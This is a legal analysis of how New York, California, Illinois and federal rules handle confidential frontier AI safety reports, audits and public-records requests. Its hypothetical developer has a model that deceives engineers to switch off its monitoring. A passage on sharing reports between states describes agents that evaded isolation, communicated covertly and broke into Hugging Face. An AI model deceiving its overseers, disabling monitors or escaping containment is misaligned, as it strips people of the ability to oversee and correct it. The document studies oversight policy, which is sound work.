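The 72 hours run either from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred or from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The act does not specify which applies when the two differ. Suppose Northlight's engineers discover on a Monday morning that an agent deceived them in order to switch off their monitoring, and the company's lawyers decide on Friday that this was a critical safety incident. Under the better reading, the report is due on Thursday, because otherwise a company could delay reporting by delaying its decision.

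California would not need Northlight's report for another week and a half, though New York's will probably be thinner for arriving so early.

California lets officials read internal-use reports only if they need the information, while New York requires only that they have permission. New York's act sets no standard for granting that permission, so DIGIT could authorize its whole staff. DIGIT must also protect the reports from "unauthorized access", which would cover break-ins as well as access by staff without permission.

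New York's officials can share more within government than California's can. Unlike Cal OES, DIGIT has express permission to pass on both Northlight's July report that a model had disabled its monitoring and the March summary that had warned of this danger. The recipients could then ask what the company did in the four months between the two documents.

DIGIT also has fewer reasons to withhold a file. The act's suggested grounds for sharing one include the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need to coordinate with other agencies. DIGIT does not have to consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. As in California, it does not have to warn the developer first or obtain a promise of secrecy from the recipient.

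A report stays exempt from disclosure after DIGIT passes it on. If DIGIT sends an incident report to the Attorney General, a journalist cannot obtain it by requesting the Attorney General's copy. As in California, though, the exemption would not cover a 24-hour warning of imminent danger that the developer sent only to a city police department.

New York's legislature gave no reason for any of this secrecy, whereas California's gave a single sentence. None of the ten findings in New York's act explains why the reports should be exempt, and in several of them the legislature praises transparency.

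DIGIT can designate a federal incident reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to the state's, and developers could then report under that standard instead. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds such provisions in the California and Illinois laws as well. A developer that chose the federal standard would have to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it filed the original with the federal agency. New York's exemption probably covers only DIGIT's copy, so a requester could also ask the federal agency for the report.

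New York's annual reports start a year later than California's but can contain more. From January 1, 2028, DIGIT must give the governor and legislative leaders of both parties anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report must also include "any information" DIGIT considers relevant to frontier model safety and any changes to the act that it recommends. Unlike California's report, it could therefore cover internal-use summaries. DIGIT could disclose how many summaries it received, or that several companies had described the same weakness, subject to the same limits on sensitive information.

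### The exemption's wrong cross-reference

New York's exemption may not cover the internal-use summaries, because of what looks like a drafting mistake. Section 1422(6) exempts incident reports that developers submit to DIGIT under that section. It also exempts a "report" on a developer's assessments of the catastrophic risk of using its models internally, if the report is "pursuant to" section 1421. But section 1421 deals with the frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish, and does not require anybody to send DIGIT anything. The duty to send internal-use summaries is in section 1422(2).

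The most likely explanation is careless copying. California's act puts the duty to send the summaries in its transparency section, and its exemption refers to that section. New York's drafters moved the duty to the reporting section and apparently forgot to update the reference.

A journalist who wanted Northlight's March summary could reasonably argue that the exemption does not cover it. Northlight sent the document under section 1422, but the exemption refers to section 1421. The exemption also covers a "report", while section 1422(2) uses the word "summary". New York courts read exemptions from the Freedom of Information Law narrowly.

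New York's legislature has written much broader exemptions than the RAISE Act's in other laws. In the versions published by the New York State Senate, section 711-c, a cybersecurity law, exempts reports, assessments, records and "any information contained or used in its preparation". Section 995-b exempts any cybersecurity incident report that a local government submits to the homeland security division, along with records of ransom payments. The RAISE Act's exemption points to a section that requires no filing, a problem neither of these laws has.

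Northlight would have the stronger argument. Section 1421 requires the company to describe in its framework how it assesses the risks of internal use, and to follow that framework. An assessment can therefore be made "pursuant to" section 1421 even if the summary goes to DIGIT under section 1422. The journalist's reading would leave this half of the exemption with nothing to protect, because no such report exists. Courts avoid readings that leave words without effect.

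Section 1422(2) also helps Northlight because it requires DIGIT to provide a way to submit the summaries "confidentially" and to restrict who reads them. In *Burns* (1986), New York's highest court accepted that a statute can make records confidential without mentioning the Freedom of Information Law if the legislature's intention is clear, as it seems to be here.

The legislature does not appear to have corrected the reference. The New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), the codified version of section 1422, was last revised on April 3, 2026, a week after Hochul signed the amendment. Replacing one section number would fix the problem, but DIGIT probably cannot do this by rule, because an agency's regulation does not normally create an exemption from the Freedom of Information Law.

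If the journalist won, the law's general exceptions would protect only parts of the summary. One exception covers trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. Suppose the summary describes an unusual training technique, a way a model could switch off Northlight's monitoring, and the company's decision to keep using the model anyway. The first exception should cover the technique. Other exceptions, for information that could endanger somebody's life or safety or weaken computer security, might cover the way to switch off the monitoring.

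DIGIT would find it hard to withhold the admission, which would help a rival no more than the failure rate in Northlight's Model Report. The general exceptions would therefore protect the passages most likely to cause harm if disclosed, but not the one of most interest to the public. That may be better than exempting the whole document, though the legislature evidently did not intend it. DIGIT would also have to review each summary and justify what it removed.

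The same uncertainty affects copies sent to the Attorney General. One sentence of the act directs DIGIT to consider sending "reports or summaries," and the next exempts any "report" that DIGIT transmits. If a summary is not a report, DIGIT could lose the exemption for the Attorney General's copy as well as its own.

### Rules that could add to the files

DIGIT could change what the state receives without new legislation, because section 1429 authorizes it to adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine contrasts this with California's law, which gives the responsible agency no broad rulemaking power.

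Under section 1429, DIGIT may also consider further reporting or publication requirements to promote safety and transparency. The examples given are "post-critical safety incident information, sharing plans and protocols", and sending frontier AI frameworks to the office. The comma after "information" may be a mistake, because the phrase would make better sense without it, as plans for sharing information after an incident.

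The power to "consider" a requirement probably includes the power to impose it, because the preceding sentence lets DIGIT adopt rules, and there would be little point in considering requirements that it could never adopt. A developer might still object, and DIGIT could more easily defend a duty close to one of the listed examples.

It could, for instance, require a second report once the developer has found the cause of an incident, which would supply much of the detail missing from a report due within 72 hours. It could also order developers to publish a short account of an incident after they have fixed the fault. Neither state's law now guarantees the public such an account.

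A rule on frameworks could restore part of the 2025 version. The act lets a developer redact documents when it "publishes" them. A copy sent only to DIGIT is not published, so the state could argue that the developer must send the full text. Officials would then see the trade secrets and security details that the developer had redacted from the version on its website.

The act's exemption covers incident reports under section 1422 and reports of internal-use assessments, but it does not mention frameworks. If DIGIT demanded Northlight's full framework under a new rule, it would have to rely on the general exceptions to keep the redacted passages from the public. Those passages should often qualify, since Northlight could redact them only for reasons such as trade secrecy or security. Companies would still have good reason to ask for a wider exemption before the rule took effect.

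Other ideas for the state go beyond reporting. Hochul has raised the possibility of a "kill switch" for AI, Spangler reported. A rule under section 1429 probably could not impose one, because nothing in the act requires developers to be able to shut down a model. The proposed RAISE Act 2.0, which is not law, would require independent, state-licensed audits, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

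The federal government could also try to block the act. President Trump's December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. If a court struck down the reporting duties after developers had begun to file, DIGIT would still hold the reports. Under the act, the remaining provisions stay in force if a court invalidates one, so the exemption for those reports would probably survive.

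### Sharing reports with other states

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) bases its proposal on New York's broad sharing power. Narayan suggests that states exchange confidential AI safety reports over an existing secure platform for financial regulation. DIGIT's parent department is a natural agency to start the exchange because it is a financial regulator.

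Narayan is concerned that developers run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products have. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to test the agents' hacking abilities. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and worked together to reach the internet. A state that sees only what a company publishes at release could know nothing about an unreleased model.

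Narayan is probably right that New York doesn't need a new law to send the reports. Section 1422 refers to "other governmental entities" without limiting them to New York, and lists coordination with other agencies as a reason to share. It also covers internal-use summaries, which matter most to Narayan's argument.

Protecting the reports is harder once another state receives them, because New York cannot exempt a document from that state's public-records law. If DIGIT sent Northlight's summary to a state with no AI law of its own, that state would have to release it unless one of its general exceptions applied. A promise of confidentiality to New York might not help, since an agency usually cannot contract out of its own records law. One state with weak exceptions could therefore make the summary public.

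Sharing New York's reports is riskiest with the states that would gain the most from them. A state without an AI law gets no such reports of its own, but it is also unlikely to have a public-records exemption written for them. California has such an exemption and already receives similar reports from the same companies, so sharing would mainly give it incident reports sooner. Even there, a requester could argue that the exemption, which applies to incident reports submitted to Cal OES, does not cover a copy from another state's regulator.

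The platform might reduce the problem if officials elsewhere could read a report without keeping a copy. Whether that would be enough depends on each state's definition of a public record. DIGIT must also limit internal-use reports to "personnel authorized to know", so it could authorize named officials in other states but not every user of a nationwide system. A platform holding many companies' reports would also be a more attractive target for hackers than one office's files.

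A better reporting channel would not have produced a report about Hugging Face either if OpenAI had no duty to write one. An internal-use summary might have included the danger, but only if OpenAI had assessed it, and the summary could have arrived months later.

DIGIT, like Cal OES, could avoid much of the legal risk by writing its own warning that omits the company's name and the exact method. Other states mainly need to know that agents can find unexpected ways to communicate, and which precautions help. Such a warning would do little damage if a recipient had to release it. DIGIT could also send it to every state and to other developers without waiting for a shared platform.

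## Outside auditors as readers: Illinois, California and a New York bill

Officials are the only outsiders sure to receive the confidential reports that California and New York require, and a small office may lack the time or expertise to check them. Some lawmakers also want developers to open their files to an independent auditor. The auditor compares the files with what the developer has promised and published, and the public sees the auditor's conclusions but not the files. In the same way, shareholders read an auditor's opinion on a company's accounts without seeing the invoices behind it.

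Suppose Northlight tells New York in a confidential summary that one of its models might learn to switch off its monitoring, but says in its public transparency report that the monitoring is reliable. An auditor who had read both could say publicly that they conflict without explaining how the model might switch off the monitoring.

Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California has passed two laws about auditors but does not yet require frontier developers to hire an auditor, and New York has only a pending bill.

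### Illinois: a yearly audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect on January 1, 2027, but large frontier developers do not need a frontier AI framework or an auditor until January 1, 2028. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days to start. The act requires an audit every year but sets no deadline for finishing it, so the first report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

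The auditor checks whether the developer complies with section 10 of the act, which covers the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries, false statements and redactions. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in section 15, so the auditor does not have to check whether Northlight reported every incident. Yet the act lets developers follow a federal standard instead only if that standard requires audits to cover incident reporting as well.

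The audit mostly checks whether a company has kept its own promises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit's purpose as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". If Northlight promises in its framework only to "consider" pausing a dangerous model, it can consider a pause, keep running the model and still pass the audit.

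The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The act does not mention access to models or staff, so a developer might argue that the auditor can read its test results but cannot rerun the tests or question the testers. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy or remove documents, restrict note-taking, require all reading to take place on the developer's premises, and impose confidentiality terms.

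The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explain any material deviation. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, name the people who worked on the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest and describe the kind of information they reviewed.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Either office can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still make the redactions that the act allows in public documents. An auditor chosen by the developer can therefore read more than the audit rules let the state read. In the EU, by contrast, the Commission appoints the outside evaluators, who work for it.

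The Attorney General might obtain the full report in a lawsuit. Only that office can sue for penalties, which have the same limits as New York's. Skipping the audit counts as a violation.

### What Illinois can withhold

The legislature evidently expected officials to hold some confidential audit material. The act exempts any unredacted audit report that either office holds, along with the auditor's notes and work papers, from the state's Freedom of Information Act. It also exempts reports on internal use and incident reports, which developers must send to both offices within 72 hours. This avoids California's problem, where one office holds the reports and another enforces the law.

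Illinois also made a drafting mistake. The last exemption covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but the whistleblower rules are in section 20, and section 30 only preserves duties under other laws. A journalist who wanted an employee's tip could argue that the exemption does not cover it. Illinois could answer, as New York could, that a court should not read an exemption so that it covers nothing.

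Illinois's rules on which staff may read reports on internal use, and where officials may send incident reports, follow California's. The public will get an anonymized yearly report on incidents, starting in January 2029. By then the public should also have some redacted audit reports, which may be more informative because they name the developer.

### California: rules for auditors, but no required audit

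California came close to requiring audits in 2025. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2026 analysis, *SB 813*, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and would have sent the results to the Attorney General. The enacted law has no such requirement.

The two laws that California enacted on September 9, 2026 regulate potential auditors. SB 813 concerns independent verification organizations, which assess the risks of AI systems and choose how to measure those risks. According to the official digest of the final act, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to act on selecting and regulating these organizations. Each organization must report annually to the agency and the Legislature, beginning no sooner than 12 months after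 its designation.

The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the act's author, calls this a voluntary framework. The digest mentions no right to see a developer's files, no confidentiality rule and no public summary of an individual assessment. An organization would presumably have to negotiate access and confidentiality with each developer. The annual reports may not cover individual models, such as Northlight's newest, because earlier versions of the bill had them assess the adequacy of existing evaluation resources and safeguards across the whole field.

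AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may offer or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering, according to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The digest does not mention publishing the report or sending a copy to the state, though a later law requiring audits could require either step.

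An early version of AB 1405 restricted when an auditor could disclose a client's confidential information. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's July 2025 analysis, *AB 1405* (2025), the auditor would have needed the client's written permission, a subpoena, an official inquiry from a regulator or one of a few other reasons, such as peer review. An auditor who found that Northlight had hidden a dangerous failure could therefore have told the Attorney General in response to an inquiry, but not unprompted. The digest of the final act does not mention this rule, although it refers to standards of "independence, objectivity, and integrity" that may include something similar.

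Both laws make more sense as preparation for a later audit requirement. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Governor Newsom has ordered agencies to speed up work on both laws, and the state's November recommendations would require independent testing and verification from training through release, according to the California Governor's Office. Ziosi also argues that California needs a stronger supply of evaluators.

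### New York: bill S10373

Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced S10373 on May 15, 2026, as an addition to the RAISE Act. According to the bill tracker page *Require Outside AI Audits*, which reproduces the text, S10373 was still in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee in mid-November, and an Assembly version, A11636, was also in committee. If neither passes before the legislative session ends this month, the sponsors will have to introduce new bills.

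Under the bill, Northlight would hire a "third party verifier" every year. Northlight would have to give the verifier everything it had filed with DIGIT, the state's AI office, along with unredacted versions of its published documents and anything else the verifier reasonably needed. The verifier could therefore compare the confidential warning about monitoring, any later incident report and the full text of the transparency report.

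The verifier would then write a report on four questions:

- whether Northlight had followed its frontier AI framework, and where it had not;
- where the framework was too vague for anyone to judge compliance;
- whether Northlight's redactions were lawful;
- whether Northlight's statements about catastrophic risk, to the public or to officials, conflicted with the verifier's findings.

The question about redactions would close a gap in current law, which lets a developer decide for itself which passages are trade secrets and gives DIGIT no express right to read them. If Northlight had blacked out that its safeguards failed in 12 of 100 attempts, the verifier could report that the redaction was unlawful but could not restore the number. The Attorney General would have to sue Northlight for failing to publish a compliant document.

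The verifier would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing the report, and Northlight would have 15 more days to link to it. Northlight would keep the report for at least five years and let DIGIT or the Attorney General inspect an unredacted copy on request. The bill would add the full report to the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Law itself, avoiding a doubtful cross-reference like the one in the RAISE Act.

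| | Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | New York S10373 (pending) |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the public summary | Developer | Verifier |
| Deadline for the summary | 30 days after the developer receives the report | 60 days after the verifier finishes the report |
| Redacted copy of the report for the public | Yes | No |
| What officials can read on request | Redacted report | Unredacted report |
| State approval of auditors | None | Accreditation, required from 2029 |
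| Source of the auditor's security rules | Developer | DIGIT, by July 2028 |

### Support and opposition

Some of the largest developers want audits. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis of a de facto national standard. Anthropic argued in 2024 that governments should develop outside testing gradually. By June 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory testing and auditing like that for airplanes, with the power to block a release.

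Gounardes's memo on S10373 suggests why a company might welcome an audit. A developer that suspects its rivals of cutting corners has a reason to do the same, and an auditor could reassure it about them without revealing their secrets. The memo adds that the Attorney General may not have the resources to investigate every large developer.

An auditor would contribute most where outsiders cannot test a system. The Assembly committee's analysis cites two faults that outsiders found: ProPublica, a news organization, reported racial bias in software that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, and Twitter users noticed that the site's photo-cropping tool favored white faces. People outside the companies could examine the results of both systems, but nobody outside Northlight can examine a model that only its engineers use.

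The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade groups opposed AB 1405 in a letter, calling the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals with clear standards and a duty to protect trade secrets unless the law compels disclosure. The Business Software Alliance made a similar complaint to the Senate Judiciary Committee and preferred impact assessments, which companies can carry out themselves. California's two laws address part of this objection by dealing with auditors first, but Illinois developers will need auditors a year before California's registry has to open.

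TechNet also warned, about an earlier version of SB 813, that each state could adopt its own, possibly conflicting, idea of best practice. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the three states' laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Checking a company against its own framework fits that view because the state doesn't have to write technical rules, but it also lets the company write a framework that is easy to meet.

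### Who pays the auditor

In Illinois and under the New York bill, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither text allows the fee to depend on the result, but the developer also decides whom to hire the next year. If an auditor reports three serious failures, Northlight can replace it without giving a reason. Readers in Illinois could at least notice the change, because each report names the people who worked on it.

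Illinois also bars an audit if either side has "a financial interest" in the other. This clearly covers shares but may not cover a consulting contract. Gounardes's memo compares the proposed audits to those of financial statements, where consulting has been a notorious problem. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron before its collapse in 2001, earned more from consulting for the company than from auditing it. AB 1405 is broader and rules out any financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

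Accreditation makes an auditor answerable to the accrediting body as well as to its client. Under S10373, DIGIT would consider a verifier's expertise and its ability to handle conflicts of interest, and could later revoke its approval. But DIGIT has only begun to hire the staff who would have to judge this specialized work, and if it refused too many applicants, developers could be left with no verifier to hire. Illinois lets the developer choose its auditor, provided the auditor is competent and has experience working with experts in frontier model safety.

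California's registry is a weaker check than accreditation if registering mainly means supplying information and paying a fee. But according to its digest, AB 1405 gives the agency power to investigate auditors and remove them. It also exempts licensed accountants from some independence rules under certain conditions, perhaps because their profession already has its own. An accounting license is little evidence, though, that someone can tell whether a model has deceived its overseers.

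None of these rules changes who pays the auditor. In its proposed framework, which the Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic suggests using government money or a pooled fund so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer. That would address the problem more directly than another conflict-of-interest rule, but none of the three states has adopted it for frontier audits.

### What a summary can leave out

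Suppose Northlight promises in its framework to stop using any model that can disable its monitoring. The auditor finds that a model disabled its monitoring and that engineers kept using the model for six weeks. The public needs to know that Northlight broke its promise, but not how the model disabled the monitoring.

In Illinois, Northlight would write the "high-level" summary itself, and the act doesn't define that term. Northlight could write that it had "substantially complied, with one deviation now resolved". But the auditor must explain material deviations in the redacted report, which limits how much a vague summary can hide. Northlight could black out the technical method on cybersecurity grounds, but it would have to describe the kind of redaction and the reason for it, and would struggle to justify hiding the six weeks. If it hid them anyway, the next year's auditor could object,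 because the audit covers redactions.

New York's bill would have the verifier write the summary, and the verifier has less reason than the developer to play down a failure. But readers would have no redacted report to compare with the summary. The bill requires the verifier to leave out anything that would jeopardize trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it leaves DIGIT to set the required contents by regulation. Until DIGIT adopted those regulations, a verifier could probably comply with a few bland paragraphs. The bill also doesn't prohibit a contract that lets the developer review the summary before publication.

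The best arrangement would include both a summary by the auditor and a redacted copy of the report. Anthropic's framework goes further than either text by letting evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the developer treated them. Evaluators would also get access to the developer's most capable models and publish their own view of the risk, which a compliance audit need not contain.

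The Illinois act does not require the auditor to warn the state about an urgent finding, and the developer can impose confidentiality terms, with no stated exception for emergencies. An auditor who discovered an unreported incident in March might put it in a report that nobody else outside Northlight sees until autumn. A separate amendment to the state's Whistleblower Act forbids employers from retaliating against employees who disclose violations of the AI law in good faith. This might stop the audit firm from firing a staff member who disclosed a violation, but it would not stop Northlight from dropping the firm.

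### Whether more readers mean more leaks

Each additional reader gives thieves another person to trick, bribe or hack. An auditor with several clients could be an especially attractive target, because its records might describe weaknesses in several developers' models. Trade secrets shared with an auditor should keep their legal protection if a contract requires the auditor to keep them confidential, but the contract cannot recover stolen files.

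Illinois reduces this danger by allowing on-site reading and bans on copying. An audit firm that keeps no copies has few documents for hackers to steal, but it also has little evidence to support its findings if Northlight later disputes them. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would instead have required auditors to keep the documents supporting their results for at least ten years. A workable compromise would be for the auditor to keep a sealed record on the developer's premises, with a fingerprint of each file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) stored elsewhere. Neither the Illinois act nor the New York bill provides for this.

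Auditors can also take a developer's secrets to their next job. An early version of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months, while the digest of the final act describes a ban during the audit itself. Either rule protects independence, but neither would stop an auditor from moving to a competitor. S10373 would let DIGIT bar a verifier's former employees from working for any frontier developer for a time, which would protect the secrets as well. But a long ban could discourage the few people qualified to do the work.

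## US federal access to models and the files it creates

The US government can test a frontier model before its public release, but no AI statute specifies which of the resulting files federal officials must keep secret. The government's access depends on an executive order and on agreements with developers. Those agreements also govern confidentiality, along with general laws, most of which are much older than frontier models.

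President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. This period ends when the partners get the model, and public release may come later.

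The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered frontier models, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The term therefore differs from "frontier model" under California or New York law, and computing power alone does not determine whether a model is covered.

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, security and nondisclosure, but states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government. If an official leaked Northlight's training method, Northlight could not sue for a breach of the order. It would have to rely on a signed agreement, or on prosecutors choosing to bring a case under the Trade Secrets Act.

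Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, test their major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to share early versions of their models with the department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

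CAISI published some of its reviews. In June, Trump administration officials told it to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order, Gizmodo reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. No law had required CAISI to publish its reviews, so officials could stop publication with an instruction.

### What the government holds

| File | Likely holder | Main obstacle to a public request |
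|---|---|---|
| Text of the framework | Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House | The government says it is exempt on security and other grounds |
| Messages naming trusted partners | The same office and the Commerce Department | The government says they are exempt on security and commercial grounds |
| Cyber benchmarks and results | NSA | Classification |
| Model evaluations | CAISI | Commercial confidentiality, and classification for some |
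| Reports of software vulnerabilities | GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse that the Treasury leads | A 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information |

The Congressional Research Service says participating companies may face probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and adversarial tests. The answers would resemble the technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can demand. The Service also warns that collecting such details in federal systems could attract attackers.

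Whether the public can obtain a file depends partly on which agency holds it. A 1959 law lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its activities, so a Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) request to the NSA would probably fail even if the file were unclassified. CAISI has no comparable law. FOIA doesn't cover staff who only advise the president, but the National Cyber Director's office has proposed its own FOIA regulations and answers requests.

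### Licensing in practice

On June 12, ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the company had ninety minutes to comply with the directive and suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide as a result. While the controls were in place, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The department lifted the controls on June 30.

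Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article in the legal publication Lawfare. He asks which models it covers, who can read the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. He had made the argument in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, for the Center for American Progress. He wrote that no single step created a licensing regime, but that the steps together amount to one because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

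The order says it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Just Security adds that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the order invokes none. But export-control law is a statute, and a developer that expects the government to use it again has good reason to treat a request as an instruction. Conner's description therefore seems fair for June. It is less certain to fit the framework, because agencies finished the framework only at the end of July and outsiders cannot see how it works.

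Secrecy makes the power easier to abuse. Conner imagines officials giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and denying it to the other. Nobody outside the process could detect this without knowing the names of the trusted partners.

### The request for the framework

When the framework was ready in August, an unnamed White House official told reporters that it was unclassified but the administration was not going to "broadcast" it to everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear who the trusted partners would be or whether foreign governments could qualify.

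Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of August 4, it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' September *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting found no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, such as an unreleased OpenAI model's break-in at Hugging Face. Companies had commented on a draft, but those briefed on the framework were largely relying on memory.

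On September 9, a coalition asked the president to publish the White House AI framework, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had already filed FOIA requests in August and sued four agencies on September 1. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit supports rigorous testing of frontier models but wants to know how the government decides which ones to approve. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks.

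The government soon sent 132 pages. Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". Later that month, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories of record. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

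The refusal came in a letter of October 30, with an index describing each record. As Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) recounts, the government withheld all 60 pages:

- the seven-page framework, dated July 31;
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated May 24;
- 28 messages, 46 pages in all, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a model.

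The earliest message in this index dates from June 25, more than a month before the framework, so officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules. The government cited only the draft order as the legal authority for the framework. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether the government may withhold the records.

### How the exemptions apply

Anyone can make a FOIA request, and if the requester sues, the agency has to justify what it withholds. It must also release any part of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. Since 2016, an agency has generally been able to withhold exempt material only if it foresees some harm from disclosure or another law prohibits it.

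Exemption 1 covers properly classified national security information. The government claims it for the framework, although an official called the framework unclassified in August. That statement weakens the claim but does not necessarily defeat it, because the 2009 executive order on classification lets a senior official classify a document after someone has requested it. Judges usually defer to agencies on what would endanger national security. Protect Democracy's best chance is probably to ask the judge to read the seven pages in private and separate ordinary procedures, such as deadlines, from anything sensitive.

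The other grounds for withholding the framework look weaker. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and the government relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. That act protects details of cyber threats and defences that companies share with the government, and a set of rules for reviewing models does not seem to fit that description. Exemption 5 protects internal advice and deliberation, so it suits the draft order much better than a finished framework whose contents officials presented to companies.

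Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from a person outside the federal government, so it will matter most for developers' own documents. Until 2019, an agency that wanted to withhold information it had required a company to supply often had to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a newspaper's request for the amount of food-stamp money each store received.

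The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether the assurance is required. The harm requirement added in 2016 may bring back part of the old test, but courts have disagreed about how much it adds.

Under *Argus Leader*, Northlight's failure rate of 12 in 100 is easier to withhold than it would be in the EU, because Northlight does not have to show that a rival could use the number. Northlight has a good claim to confidentiality if it keeps its test results private and gave them to CAISI in confidence, provided a court accepts that a safety result is "commercial".

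The answer may change if CAISI ran the test itself. The number would then be the government's own finding, and Exemption 4 would protect it only to the extent that it revealed something Northlight had supplied. A promise of secrecy in Northlight's agreement with CAISI would not by itself exempt the number, because an agency cannot create a FOIA exemption by contract. The names of the trusted partners raise the same problem. The government says it derived them from companies' confidential customer lists, which are typical commercial information. But officials decided which customers to approve, and a court could treat that decision differently. If Exemption 1 applies, the court would not need to decide whether Exemption 4 does.

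### The White House Accord

Six AI companies signed a separate set of voluntary commitments with the president on September 29. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes them as covering internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves". The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026).

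A voluntary commitment gives the public no legal right to an auditor's findings. FOIA applies to records that agencies hold, so if Northlight's auditor reported only to Northlight, a journalist could not use FOIA to get the report. If Northlight gave the report to a federal agency, FOIA would apply, but Exemption 4 would probably protect much of the report from disclosure. Illinois will require developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report.

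### A California report in Washington

SB 53's records exemption does not bind federal agencies. Suppose Cal OES sends CAISI the report from Northlight about a model that disabled its monitoring. If a journalist requests CAISI's copy, CAISI can withhold it only under a federal exemption.

FOIA Exemption 4 is the most likely to apply. The report came from outside the federal government, whether Northlight or California counts as its source. California's exemption also helps show that Northlight expected the report to be kept private.

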